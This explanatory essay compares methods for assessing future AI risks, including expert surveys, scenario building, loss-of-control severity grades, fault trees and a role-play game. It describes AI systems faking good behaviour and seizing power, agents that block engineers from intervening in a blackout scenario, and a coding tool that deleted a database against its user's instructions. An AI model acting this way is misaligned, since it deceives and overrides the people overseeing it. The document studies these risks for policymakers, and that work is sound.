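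By June 2024 the list had settled at 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, according to the OECD (2024) summary of the fifth meeting. The OECD published the results that November in *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), which presents ten priorities of each kind.

The OECD's *AI's potential futures* lists ten priority risks but does not include loss of control by name. The nearest entry is "misaligned objectives", the difficulty of specifying goals that match what people intend. The example is a recruitment tool that repeats past discrimination, though the entry also mentions possible catastrophic consequences as AI becomes more autonomous. The entry is fourth on the list, but the OECD doesn't say that the list is ranked. Another entry covers disasters in critical systems, including failures of the electricity supply.

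Misaligned objectives are a possible cause of losing control, while the loss itself is an outcome, so the result depends partly on how staff divided the list. The experts also disagreed about loss of control, and the group's leaders proposed examining the debate more closely so that policymakers could understand the different sides. When experts disagree, an average leaves out what a parliament most needs to know, since a score of 5 could mean that everyone chose 5 or that half chose 0 and half chose 10. According to the OECD (2025), one participant at a later meeting suggested publishing the distribution of answers instead of a consensus.

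MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a Delphi survey of 272 experts that covered only risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continue. The paper's examples of catastrophic harm are more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. These differ greatly in severity, since a single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85 per cent. They surely aren't, because one cyberattack could count under several headings, but the calculation shows how separately judged risks can add up to a high overall probability.

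### Vivid futures and their likelihood

Readers of Ana's story may think such a blackout is likely, although the story contains no evidence that it is. In an experiment on this effect published in 1978, John Carroll asked people to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won the upcoming American presidential election. A Carter victory seemed more likely to those who had imagined it than to those who had imagined a Ford victory.

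The problem affects experts too. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group, made up largely of professional analysts, how probable it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break. The combination can't be more probable than the break alone, but the average estimate was 0.47 per cent for the combination and 0.14 per cent for the break. The invasion made the story easier to believe by supplying a reason for the break, as the hacked batteries do for Ana's blackout.

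Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. When the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, imagining them made the students think infection more likely. When the symptoms were vague, such as an inflamed liver, students who tried to imagine them thought infection less likely than students who only read the description. In a workshop on advanced AI, participants can easily picture a care home in a blackout, but many would struggle to picture software that behaves well only while someone is testing it. The exercise could therefore leave them too worried about the blackout and not worried enough about the software.

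These experiments involved elections, diplomacy and an illness, not technologies decades away, and the wider evidence is mixed. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed research on vividness in 1982 and found little consistent support for the idea that vivid information influences judgement more than dull information. Asking people to imagine an event happening seems to have a more reliable effect than describing it vividly. Unfortunately, participants in threatcasting and Black Mirror brainstorming spend most of their time imagining events happening.

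Supporters can reply that these methods are meant to find harms, not weigh them, and are still useful if they sometimes raise false alarms, provided someone checks before acting. Diefenbach and colleagues recommend such a check, a later stage in which people rate plausibility, probability and severity, perhaps through a Delphi-style survey or by betting on outcomes.

The reply is sound only if the assessor keeps imagining harms separate from rating them. People who write the stories and rate them an hour later will carry the effects of imagining into their ratings. The case for dystopian methods is in some tension with this separation, because a participant who leaves with a sense of urgency has already started weighing the harms. An assessor could ask other people for the estimates and give them one plain sentence about each harm. They should estimate the general event before the specific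 one, for example, a blackout caused by false data before anyone mentions batteries. They should also score probability and severity separately. The OECD went some way towards this by planning a separate forecasting exercise, in which experts would assign probabilities to future benefits and risks and the organisers would compare their answers with those of forecasters who had good track records.

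Some decisions don't require a probability estimate. The telephone line for care homes would cost little and help in many kinds of blackout, so Parliament could approve it based on the story alone. Keeping a second control room staffed for thirty years would be expensive, so Parliament should first ask for a probability estimate from people who don't know Ana's story.

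## Combining drivers into a set of scenarios

The assessors of the hypothetical grid would by now have many separate results, including a care home whose battery runs out, a crew that practises balancing by hand every month, and neighbours who turn against a man for keeping his heating on. Parliament needs to test its plan against a small number of complete futures rather than each result alone, because several results could occur together and make each other better or worse.

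To build scenarios, assessors turn hopes and fears into drivers. The hope for a trained crew and the fear that nobody will remember how to run the grid are two values of one driver, which is whether the country keeps people who can balance supply and demand by hand. The care home's blackout results from several other things, such as how the agents check battery readings and who can reverse a cut, so it is not a driver. It belongs in the story the assessors write after combining the drivers.

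### Two axes, four futures

In the simplest method, assessors choose two drivers that they consider both important and very uncertain, name two opposite values for each, and write a story for each of the four combinations. Schoemaker and van der Heijden described this approach, known as intuitive logic, in 1992 in connection with planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell.

In 2023, Koebe, Schillings and Schwarz used this method to study how a superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, could affect the health of the world's population. They asked whether the superintelligence would dominate humans, and whether its effect on health would be good or bad.

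| | Superintelligence dominates | Humans stay dominant |
|---|---|---|
| **Health improves** | It monitors people and steers them towards healthy habits. | People use it as a tool to improve their own health. |
| **Health suffers** | Companies use it to maximise profit, whatever the cost to health. | People live in what the study calls a manipulative universe. |

A panel of experts checked the four scenarios for contradictions. Koebe et al. matched scenarios with present-day examples, such as China's social credit system for the monitored world and Facebook for the profit-maximising one.

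The health axis is a problem because health is the outcome Koebe and colleagues wanted to study. A driver should help explain the outcome, but here half the scenarios are good for health by definition. The researchers adapted earlier scenarios by Reinhart and Greiner and did not identify the driving forces separately, which may be how an outcome ended up on an axis. The assessors of the grid would make the same mistake if they chose "few blackouts" and "many blackouts" as the ends of an axis.

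In the profit-maximising world, health suffers because companies choose profit as the goal. Who sets the goal therefore matters a great deal, but the study has no axis for it. The companies' role also makes "dominates" hard to interpret. If companies direct the superintelligence, someone still controls it, so the scenario doesn't meet the usual definitions of loss of control. In the monitored world, people live longer but lose autonomy and privacy, so a reader who values those could reasonably consider it undesirable.

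Two axes are easy to draw and remember, and they may be enough when two drivers matter far more than the rest. Otherwise the assessor has to leave out important drivers or assume that they move together. Each additional yes-or-no driver doubles the number of combinations, so three drivers give 8 and nine give 512.

### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis handles larger numbers of drivers by listing every combination of outcomes and removing the inconsistent ones. For the invented grid, the assessors might choose four drivers: whether agents run the grid, whether a crew could run it without them, whether a law sets which customers lose power last, and whether neighbouring countries use similar agents. With two possible answers for each, there are 16 combinations.

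In four of these combinations, the agents don't run the grid and no crew could run it without them. Nobody would be balancing supply and demand, so the assessors can remove all four without guessing what is likely, which leaves 12. Most projects have few contradictions this clear and have to remove many combinations on weaker grounds.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, applied the method to AI as a whole in *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025), prepared between August 2024 and April 2025. The team began with 25 candidate drivers that could change major decisions, such as where to invest billions or what an international agreement should contain. It then looked for drivers that were as independent of each other as possible. It set aside some candidates, including a public backlash, a global recession and a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, as too early in the chain of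 causes, and others, including job losses, as too late. The published lists contain only 22 of the 25 candidates.

Nine drivers remained, each with a definition that lets someone answer yes or no.

| Driver | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably do well-defined mental tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paid jobs. |
| Automated AI research | Agents could make the whole process of AI research and development at least three times faster. |
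| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed AI models and biological design tools prevent misuse on a very large scale. |
| Scalable alignment | Someone knows a method that makes AI systems share their developer's goals, even when humans can no longer judge the systems' work accurately. |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. |
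| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations. |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched very large projects to gain a decisive advantage through AI. |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most advanced models. |

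The definitions are unusually concrete for this kind of work, so two readers could check whether a driver has come true. But they also let small differences change an answer. A lead counts as narrow at 11 months but not at 13, although a government would hardly notice the difference.

Dropping job losses makes sense in this method because unemployment is mostly an outcome. But it also means that one of the fears people expressed most readily in the chatbot stories can't be used to tell combinations apart. Unemployment still appears in the centre's stories, but its writers chose where to include it.

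### From 512 combinations to 210

Nine yes-or-no drivers give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The Centre for Future Generations compared drivers two or three at a time to find combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and it published four exclusions.

| Excluded combination | The centre's reason |
|---|---|
| No automated AI research, and no scalable alignment | AI would be less capable, so alignment would matter less. |
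| Escalating US–China rivalry, but no automated AI research | Governments would probably not make AI a national security priority. |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, with no multilateral agreement | Both conditions cannot hold while companies lead development. |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Futures with misuse are more relevant to policy. |

These exclusions leave five of the eight combinations of automated research, alignment and rivalry. If research is automated, alignment and rivalry can each go either way, which gives four combinations. If it isn't, two of the exclusions require alignment and rule out rivalry, which leaves one. No exclusion concerns economically useful agents, so that driver can still take either value.

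Seven of the eight combinations of the front-runner, the US lead and the agreement remain, as do three of the four combinations of open-weight models and guardrails. Since the groups don't overlap, the total is 2 × 5 × 7 × 3 = 210. The exclusions remove 302 combinations, but the remaining 210 are still too many for anyone to read.

Two of the exclusions appear to contain slips. The centre's list of drivers defines a narrow US lead as less than one year, but its explanation of one exclusion describes the same driver as a lead of *at least* one year. The list must be right, because an American company more than a year ahead of everyone would be a clear front-runner, leaving no contradiction to remove. Even with the correct definition, the contradiction holds only if the front-runner is American. If a Chinese company were more than a year ahead, the leading American developer would be behind,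 and so would also be "less than 1 year ahead". The exclusion therefore removes every future with a Chinese front-runner and no agreement, probably unintentionally.

The other slip concerns open-weight models. The centre says it left out futures in which such models exist without large-scale misuse, but the formula beside this explanation sets guardrails to 0, meaning that they fail. That would remove the futures with misuse that the centre wanted to keep, so the value should presumably be 1. Even 1 fits awkwardly, because the definition covers guardrails in closed models, which could work perfectly while people misuse open ones. Neither slip affects the count, since a pair of drivers loses one of its four combinations either way.

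The exclusion about alignment is more of a problem because it would delete Plateau, one of the centre's five published scenarios, in which AI research is not automated and nobody finds a method of scalable alignment. The centre probably meant that it stopped distinguishing between solved and unsolved alignment in futures without automated AI research. The total would still be 210, because merging two combinations leaves the same number as deleting one of them.

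### From 210 combinations to ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations describes how it did the rest of the work but gives no rule that another team could repeat. Its staff grouped the surviving combinations by broad features of the world, such as open competition between the United States and China. Within each group, they asked whether changing another driver would make a real difference to a policymaker. If it wouldn't, they merged that version into another scenario. This produced ten initial storylines, each representing 21 combinations on average. The team says it didn't aim for a fixed number, but also says it wanted no more than ten.

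The centre then consulted 20 experts from universities, civil society and government. It calls this process Delphi-inspired, but the experts commented on drafts and joined online discussions, so they probably weren't anonymous to one another, as they would be in a real Delphi survey. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but it added an ending with a long, tense stand-off after experts suggested that governments might act more cautiously. Two of the people behind *AI 2027* were among the experts, so similarities between the two projects aren't independent confirmation of either.

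The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents the result of its nine-driver study as five scenarios with two endings each. It arranges the scenarios by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether development is concentrated or spread out, so readers again start with two axes. The centre labels the endings A and B without ranking them, but one ending in each pair would be better for most people.

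| Scenario | Better ending | Worse ending | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plateau** | *A bright winter*: AI stays modest and useful. | *Decentralised mayhem*: criminals use open models for mass hacking. | A huge training run fails in one and succeeds in the other. After the success, a company releases a powerful open model and governments don't intervene. |
| **Big AI** | *The agent economy*: Europe has a competitive AI company. | *Silicon blackmail*: Europe depends on a few American companies. | The American restrictions on open models reach beyond the US only in the worse ending. |
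| **Diplomacy** | *Licensed utopia*: a treaty licenses advanced AI. | *Unstable pause*: the US and China start to relax their limits. | Researchers learn to detect deception by AI in one. In the other, AI reasoning becomes unreadable and outside researchers can't examine the best models. |
| **Arms race** | *Multipolar world*: three blocs watch each other. | *Hot war*: the US and China fight. | China blockades Taiwan and the US makes concessions, or China invades. |
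| **Take-off** | *The cognitive revolution*: AI brings abundance. | *Loss of control*: AI systems seize power. | The AI systems are sincere in one and have been pretending in the other. |

Political decisions make the difference between the two endings of Arms race and, to a large extent, between those of Big AI. A European official could use the Big AI endings to consider how to avoid dependence on a few suppliers. In Plateau and Diplomacy, a technical result comes first and people's decisions add to its effect. Plateau ends well when the leading company's most ambitious project disappoints.

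In Take-off, the same reckless choices lead to prosperity in one ending and disaster in the other, depending on whether the AI systems are aligned, which nobody in the story could check. The endings share the same story up to early 2030. A company sidelines employees who suspect its AI of faking good behaviour, nobody heeds a competitor's call to slow down, and AI systems come to run whole organisations. In one ending, the systems continue to act broadly for human welfare. In the other, drones kill dozens of leaders within a day in 2032, and people realise that most of the systems were never aligned.

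This may represent the uncertainty accurately, but it gives policymakers little help with the most important choice. They would learn more from a version that split in 2027, with the company investigating its employees' suspicions in one branch. The existing fork shows only that unsafe decisions can still lead to a good outcome.

*The cognitive revolution* is also a doubtful example of a desirable future. People are healthier and richer, but many withdraw from politics, and AI systems help create something close to a world government and no longer act solely in human interests. Someone worried about the passive form of loss of control could reasonably say that both endings of Take-off describe it, even though AI systems treat people well in one of them.

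The centre attached graphs to its stories. For example, the computing power used for the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 in Take-off, and the growth then slows over time. The centre chose these rates to match the stories, so the graphs help readers compare the scenarios but aren't forecasts or evidence for them. The centre also declined to assign probabilities to the scenarios.

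### The British scenarios for 2030

The UK Government Office for Science had used a similar method for its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which drew on more than 70 experts. The team first developed the scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

The team listed 27 uncertain factors and grouped them into five broad drivers, whereas the Brussels team discarded most of its factors. The drivers were the capability of AI, access to it, its safety, how much people use it, and the state of world politics. The team gave each driver two extreme outcomes, which made 32 (2⁵) combinations. It then compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on these to help choose five that were diverse and interesting. The writers brought back intermediate values only at the end, on a scale from 1 (low)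 to 5 (high).

| Driver | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **Open access** | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Safety** | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Use** | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| **Global cooperation** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Grouping factors keeps more of them than discarding some does, but it forces different factors to vary together. The high end of the capability driver describes AI that acts without human input, improves itself, sets its own goals and works in the physical world. A single score can't represent an AI system that is excellent at research but useless at physical tasks such as cooking, though such a system could exist.

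Experts thought high capability fitted best with a few companies controlling access, but the team still kept Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which very capable models are open to everyone. The team explored a narrower range of political outcomes, and no scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation. This is partly because GO-Science wanted officials to test their own policies against each future, so it put no new British policies into the scenarios and deliberately left out largely benign futures. It described a positive future separately and recommended backcasting as one way to use the scenarios.

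GO-Science also kept its most extreme cases out of the five scenarios. It called them wildcards, outcomes that are possible but unlikely by 2030, and offered them as sudden shocks for testing a plan. They include a superintelligence that emerges after an AI system repeatedly improves itself, the theft of a leading company's models, and the spread of brain implants that divide society. The Centre for Future Generations instead made superintelligence part of a full scenario, with several years of events leading up to it.

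A shock is quick to use and keeps one dramatic possibility from dominating the set, but it leaves out the events that led to it, so officials can't see where someone might have stopped it. Parliament could use the theft of the grid agents' software as a shock to check that the operator has a backup. It would need a full scenario to examine the gradual loss of trained engineers, because that danger doesn't happen at a single moment.

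### What events have overtaken

The low end of the British capability driver is out of date. It describes AI that responds to requests under human oversight and doesn't improve itself. GO-Science added that the autonomous agents of the time could do only relatively basic tasks. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes 50 per cent of the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which GO-Science used as an example of the frontier, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later cut its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, but even a cut of that size would leave GPT-5's figure about 49 times GPT-4's.

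AI has also begun to contribute to its own development. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. The figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and this is still far from a system that improves itself without people. Even so, self-improvement arguably now belongs among the main scenarios and not only among the wildcards.

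This affects AI Disappoints most. Investors could still lose interest before 2030, and progress could slow, but the best AI would be limited to answering requests only if developers withdrew what they have already built. The same evidence counts against the timing of the newer Plateau scenario, in which general-purpose agents struggle with long-term planning and progress levels off by late 2026.

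Open models also advanced faster than the British team could assume. GO-Science was still discussing what would happen if one approached GPT-4's ability. By April 2025, competitive open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had led the Centre for Future Generations to revise an ending of Take-off. The assumption that a few large companies would stay at or near the frontier has held up better. Disagreement about safety, access and international cooperation also remains, so most of the British scenarios are still usable if officials raise their lowest level of capability.

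### Judgement in the pruning

A critic could object that morphological analysis, although it begins with every combination, still lets in a team's preferences when the team decides what is "plausible" or "relevant". The numbers in the Brussels study give this objection a good deal of support. The team removed 64 combinations with the exclusion about the front-runner, which it at least justified as removing a contradiction. It removed 238 more with the other three exclusions because it thought those combinations unlikely or unimportant. Reducing the remaining 210 to ten took further judgement, most of it unpublished.

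Calling a combination plausible is also a judgement about its probability. The centre declined to say how likely its scenarios were, but when it removed a combination as implausible, it effectively gave that combination a probability near zero.

Selecting for relevance can mislead readers in a different way. The centre concedes that a future with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse is plausible, but it left such futures out because those with misuse were more useful for policy. A reader who noticed that powerful open models keep leading to misuse in the scenarios might take this pattern as a finding and support a ban, although the team had chosen it in advance. The British set could mislead in a similar way, because an official who knew only those five scenarios might conclude that close international cooperation on AI was unrealistic.

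In the method's defence, every small set of scenarios involves selection, and here some of it is visible. Readers of a two-axis study usually can't see which drivers were rejected. In this study, a reader who doubts that an arms race requires automated AI research can restore the combination of an arms race without it. The three drivers involved then have six permitted combinations instead of five, and the total rises from 210 to 252. Readers can't do the same for the later grouping, which is a good reason for assessors to publish which combinations each scenario represents.

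Outside experts are of limited help in choosing the scenarios. The Brussels experts saw finished drafts, and people comment more easily on a scenario they can read than on one that was never written. The British experts voted on a shortlist of 13 after the clearest rejections had been made. Voting involves more people in the judgement, but it can also remove a future that only a few specialists understand. It would be more informative to give two teams with different views the same full table and compare what each removes. Even then, a catastrophe could happen in a way that neither team's drivers cover. There is also a separate dispute about whether existential risk can be reduced to a few scenarios at all.

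Desirable futures are especially likely to be lost when scenarios are pruned for plausibility. In four of the 12 consistent combinations on the invented grid, agents run it alongside a crew that could take over. The citizens' backcast described such a crew, halfway through its monthly drill. Someone might propose removing these four because no operator would keep paying for a crew it hardly ever needs, and that might well be true if Parliament did nothing. The assessors should therefore separate combinations that can't happen from those that won't happen unless somebody acts, and keep at least one of the second kind in the final set so that Parliament sees a future its own decision could bring about.

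## Representing the loss of human control

The methods described so far all leave someone able to act. Threatcasters plan how to recover from a threat, officials test their policies against several futures, and a panel that regrets its vision of 2060 can meet again and revise it. If people permanently lost control of AI, they could no longer do any of these things.

This future also has no precedent. In their *Loss of Control Playbook* for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) looked for guidance in industries that already use the term "loss of control". In aviation, it can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path, and in road safety, that a car swings away from the line the driver is steering. Aircraft and cars have no goals of their own, so these definitions were little help in understanding AI systems that might have them. Even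 the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents went beyond what their developers had permitted, ended with people back in charge. An assessor therefore can't look up how often humans have lost control in this sense, or what happened next.

Assessors can correct a scenario of permanent loss of human control only before the loss happens, when the evidence is weakest, whereas engineers can find the cause of an ordinary blackout afterward and correct their plans.

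Another difficulty is that people write scenarios for someone who has a decision to make. An account of the world twenty years after humans lost control may be gripping, but it gives Parliament nothing to act on. The useful part of such a scenario ends at the last moment when people could have chosen differently, and the author has to decide when that was. Researchers have tried to address these difficulties by grading losses of control by severity, drawing their causes as a tree, and asking people to play out the years leading up to them.

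### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues read 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies to find out what researchers have in mind when they write about loss of control. They looked for passages that explained how an outcome would come about, either as a story or as a detailed argument, and kept those that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. The definitions came from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a bill in the US Senate, and the 2025 editions of the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. This gave them 40 scenarios.

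They then kept only the "concrete" ones, those detailed enough for them to estimate the economic cost of the outcome. Only 12 of the 40 passed. Oddly, this test can admit an abstract argument but exclude a vivid story if nobody can put a price on its ending. One of the 12 is a philosopher's five-premise argument that AI will probably lead to human extinction by 2100, which counts as concrete because economists have estimated the cost of extinction.

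For half the scenarios, Stix and colleagues found an existing estimate for the same or a similar event. For the others, they made their own rough calculation.

| What happens | Basis of the estimate | Cost | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system steals from financial institutions. | The story mentions "billions of dollars". | $3 billion | Bounded |
| Over several years, email software makes people anxious and distrustful. | Medical costs if another 1 per cent of American adults had an anxiety disorder | $6.3 billion a year | Bounded |
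| AI systems black out parts of the US and the EU. | Value of the undelivered electricity | $2.26 trillion | Bounded |
| AI-directed forces clash in Southeast Asia. | Estimates for a conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | Bounded |
| People shut down a web of automated production, followed by decades of hardship. | Fall in world output in the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion | Bounded |
| Humanity dies out (four scenarios). | Average of two estimates of what would be lost | $543.5 trillion | Strict |

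The last column gives the degree of loss. Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and can be contained only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction. The researchers put the line between deviation and bounded loss at $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted threshold from a 2011 American assessment of threats to the country, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion.

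Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, four are strict and none is a deviation. Stix and colleagues infer that the term "loss of control" doesn't cover minor failures, such as a coding tool that deleted a company's database in 2025 although its user had told it to change nothing. This may be a sensible way to use the term, but the absence of minor failures from the scenarios is weak evidence for it, because researchers who write about the future of AI have little reason to write scenarios about them.

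The degrees are supposed to combine severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) with persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). Stix and colleagues plotted the scenarios on a graph with these two axes, but they couldn't calculate persistence separately, so they used the same cost estimate for both. Every scenario therefore falls on one diagonal line, and the second axis adds no information.

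For the invented power grid, this would put some events in the wrong place on the graph. The country uses 20 gigawatts on average, or 20,000 megawatt-hours every hour. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the lower of the two values that Stix and colleagues use for undelivered electricity, a nationwide blackout costs $200 million an hour and passes $1.4 billion after seven hours. If faulty agents caused a blackout at noon and engineers switched them off and restored power that evening, the cost would make it a bounded loss of control, even though recovery was easy and the usual definitions would exclude it. The slow disappearance of trained engineers would barely appear on the graph because it saves the operator money every year, even if the country could never reverse it.

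Prices also work badly at the top of the scale. The figure for extinction is the average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate that values each human life at $50,000. That is less than five years of world output, and few people would regard extinction as equivalent to losing five years of income. Stix and colleagues concede that cost may not be a perfect measure and suggest that others could try health or well-being.

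The three degrees are more useful than the graph. When a witness tells Parliament that the agents could cause a loss of control, a member can use them to ask whether the witness means an expensive winter or harm from which the country would never recover.

### A blackout scenario for the grid

Stix and colleagues took the blackout scenario from a July 2025 post by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux. In it, American utilities give AI systems more and more control of the grid, but the systems pursue the wrong target and cause longer and more frequent blackouts. People respond by buying batteries, which increases demand, so the systems limit battery production and take over the output of power stations. By 2028, some systems block human intervention entirely. Military bases lose power because the systems treat them as inefficient users, and China threatens to intervene. Countries eventually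 remove AI from critical infrastructure, but public services get worse and unrest grows.

The invented grid could follow a similar path. Suppose the operator scores its agents on how small they keep the gap between supply and demand. Finding more power closes the gap, but so does cutting people off. In the first winter, the agents stop the steelworks more often than necessary and then start cutting off residential districts. Households buy batteries and charge them whenever the power is on, which widens the gap and brings more cuts.

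In the society-centred workshop, giving each patient a home battery was a remedy. It still helps each patient, but a million batteries charging at once create a problem. Because this problem arises from the agents' target combined with people's response to it, neither the engineers who studied the agents nor the patients who asked for batteries would easily have seen it on their own.

The agents on the invented grid could limit battery production without a new permission, because they can already order factories, including some that make batteries, to cut their electricity consumption. In a checklist for such cases, Stix and colleagues say that the people deploying an AI system should ask, for every permission, whether the task requires it and what undesirable behaviour it makes possible. Parliament could respond by listing the factories that the agents may stop, or by requiring the operator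 to count every unnecessary cut against the agents' score.

The story is about a badly designed service that someone can still correct, until the agents block the engineers from stopping the cuts and it becomes a story about loss of control. A version written for Parliament should spend most of its length on the winters before that point.

To estimate the cost of the original story at $2.26 trillion, Stix and colleagues made the simple assumption that between 5 and 15 per cent of electricity demand in the US and the EU would go unmet for three months.

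| | Electricity not delivered | Value per megawatt-hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low estimate** | 82 million megawatt-hours | $10,000 | $820 billion |
| **High estimate** | 246 million megawatt-hours | $15,000 | $3.69 trillion |
| **Average** | | | $2.26 trillion |

The playbook lists the low estimate as $0.82 billion, but this must be a typo, because the multiplication and the average both give $820 billion. The larger uncertainty is the three-month duration, which the researchers had to assume even though persistence is half of what they set out to measure. If the blackouts lasted a year, the same method would give about $9 trillion. The value per megawatt-hour also comes from outages of 8 to 16 hours, and people might suffer more, or adapt, over a whole winter. The figure doesn't include the threat of war with China.

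### Causal trees

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants use fault trees to cover many paths to disaster, rather than the single path that a blackout story follows. A fault tree starts from the accident and branches down into the events that could cause it. Barrett and Baum (2016) applied this technique to AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. At the time, IBM's Watson, which had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, was still a natural example of what AI could do.

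They considered one kind of catastrophe. People build a "seed" AI that can improve itself, it produces a series of ever more intelligent successors, and one of these becomes powerful enough to dominate the world and does great harm. Near the top of the tree are six conditions:

- It is possible for AI to reach superintelligence by improving itself.
- Someone builds a seed AI that can do this.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
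- People try to give the AI safe goals and fail.
- The AI does not develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The catastrophe requires all six conditions, so preventing any one of them would prevent it. Barrett and Baum added boxes for measures that could make some conditions less likely, including boards that review risky research, more safety work, and AI systems that restrain other AI systems. They gave no probabilities because they considered many of them too uncertain, and they described the model as a first version.

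When a tree does have probabilities, the assessor combines them according to the type of branch. An "and" branch requires all its causes, so the assessor multiplies their probabilities. For an "or" branch, which requires only one cause, the assessor calculates the chance that none occurs and subtracts it from 1. The table uses invented numbers for a month-long loss of control on the grid and treats all four causes as independent.

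| Event | What it takes | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents pursue a wrong goal. | The operator specifies the goal badly (10%) *or* the agents learn a different one (20%). | 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 | 28% |
| Nobody can take over. | There is no trained crew (30%) *or* the manual controls no longer work (10%). | 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 | 37% |
| The country loses control of the grid for a month. | The agents pursue a wrong goal *and* nobody can take over. | 0.28 × 0.37 | 10% |

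If Parliament required a crew, and this reduced the chance of having none from 30 to 5 per cent, the final figure would fall to 4 per cent. Parliament could compare that reduction with the cost of the crew, which it couldn't do if it had only a story.

The assumption of independence is the weak point. An operator short of money might write careless instructions for the agents and dismiss the crew in the same year. If the two events in the tree overlapped as much as possible, the chance of both would be 28 per cent, nearly three times the figure in the table. Long "and" chains are also very sensitive to the probabilities entered. If six independent conditions each have a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all six is less than 2 per cent, but if each has a 90 per cent chance, it is 53 per cent.

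In 2017 Baum, Barrett and Roman Yampolskiy used the tree to locate where two writers on superintelligence, Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, disagreed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith didn't use the tree in his 2021 report on power-seeking AI, but his argument has a similar "and" structure. He assigned probabilities to six premises and multiplied them to get about a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10 per cent. This breakdown lets readers who reject his estimate identify which premise they dispute.

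Barrett and Baum's tree is out of date in one important way, because it requires somebody to build a particular seed AI that then takes off. AI companies now use their models for a growing part of their own research, with people still involved, so it may never be clear which model was the seed.

### Intelligence Rising

A fault tree includes people's decisions as boxes but doesn't show why anyone would make them. Role-play is a way to find out. Shahar Avin of the University of Cambridge and his collaborators developed Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI, from an exercise without fixed rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) presents an early version, and its stated aims include identifying critical decision points and showing gaps in research.

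Players usually form four teams, two representing governments (normally the United States and China) and two representing technology companies (such as Microsoft and Tencent). Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything its members think of, and decides how to use its capacity for AI research. It may keep either choice secret. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done. The facilitator then works out the results of all the teams' choices together, taking account of each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power.

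AI advances along two tracks. One covers language and models of the world, and the other covers systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Each advance allows new products and further research, but may cause problems that the teams must use actions to address. At the fourth and highest level, a team can deploy AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The facilitator then rolls dice to decide whether the system is safe.

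*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. It identifies twelve recurring patterns. Companies nearly always raced each other when research was public. They told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it until the end. Spying was widespread, and a team that had led for most of a game could lose its advantage when another team stole its work. Governments mostly reacted to the previous generation of AI. The global stability score started at 7 out of 10 and typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

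Several teams often reached the highest level in the same final turn. Each then rolled separately, and one unsafe system was enough for a bad ending, as in an "or" branch. If two teams each had an 80 per cent chance of a safe system (an invented figure), the chance that both were safe would be only 64 per cent. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly, and when they did, somebody usually broke the agreement.

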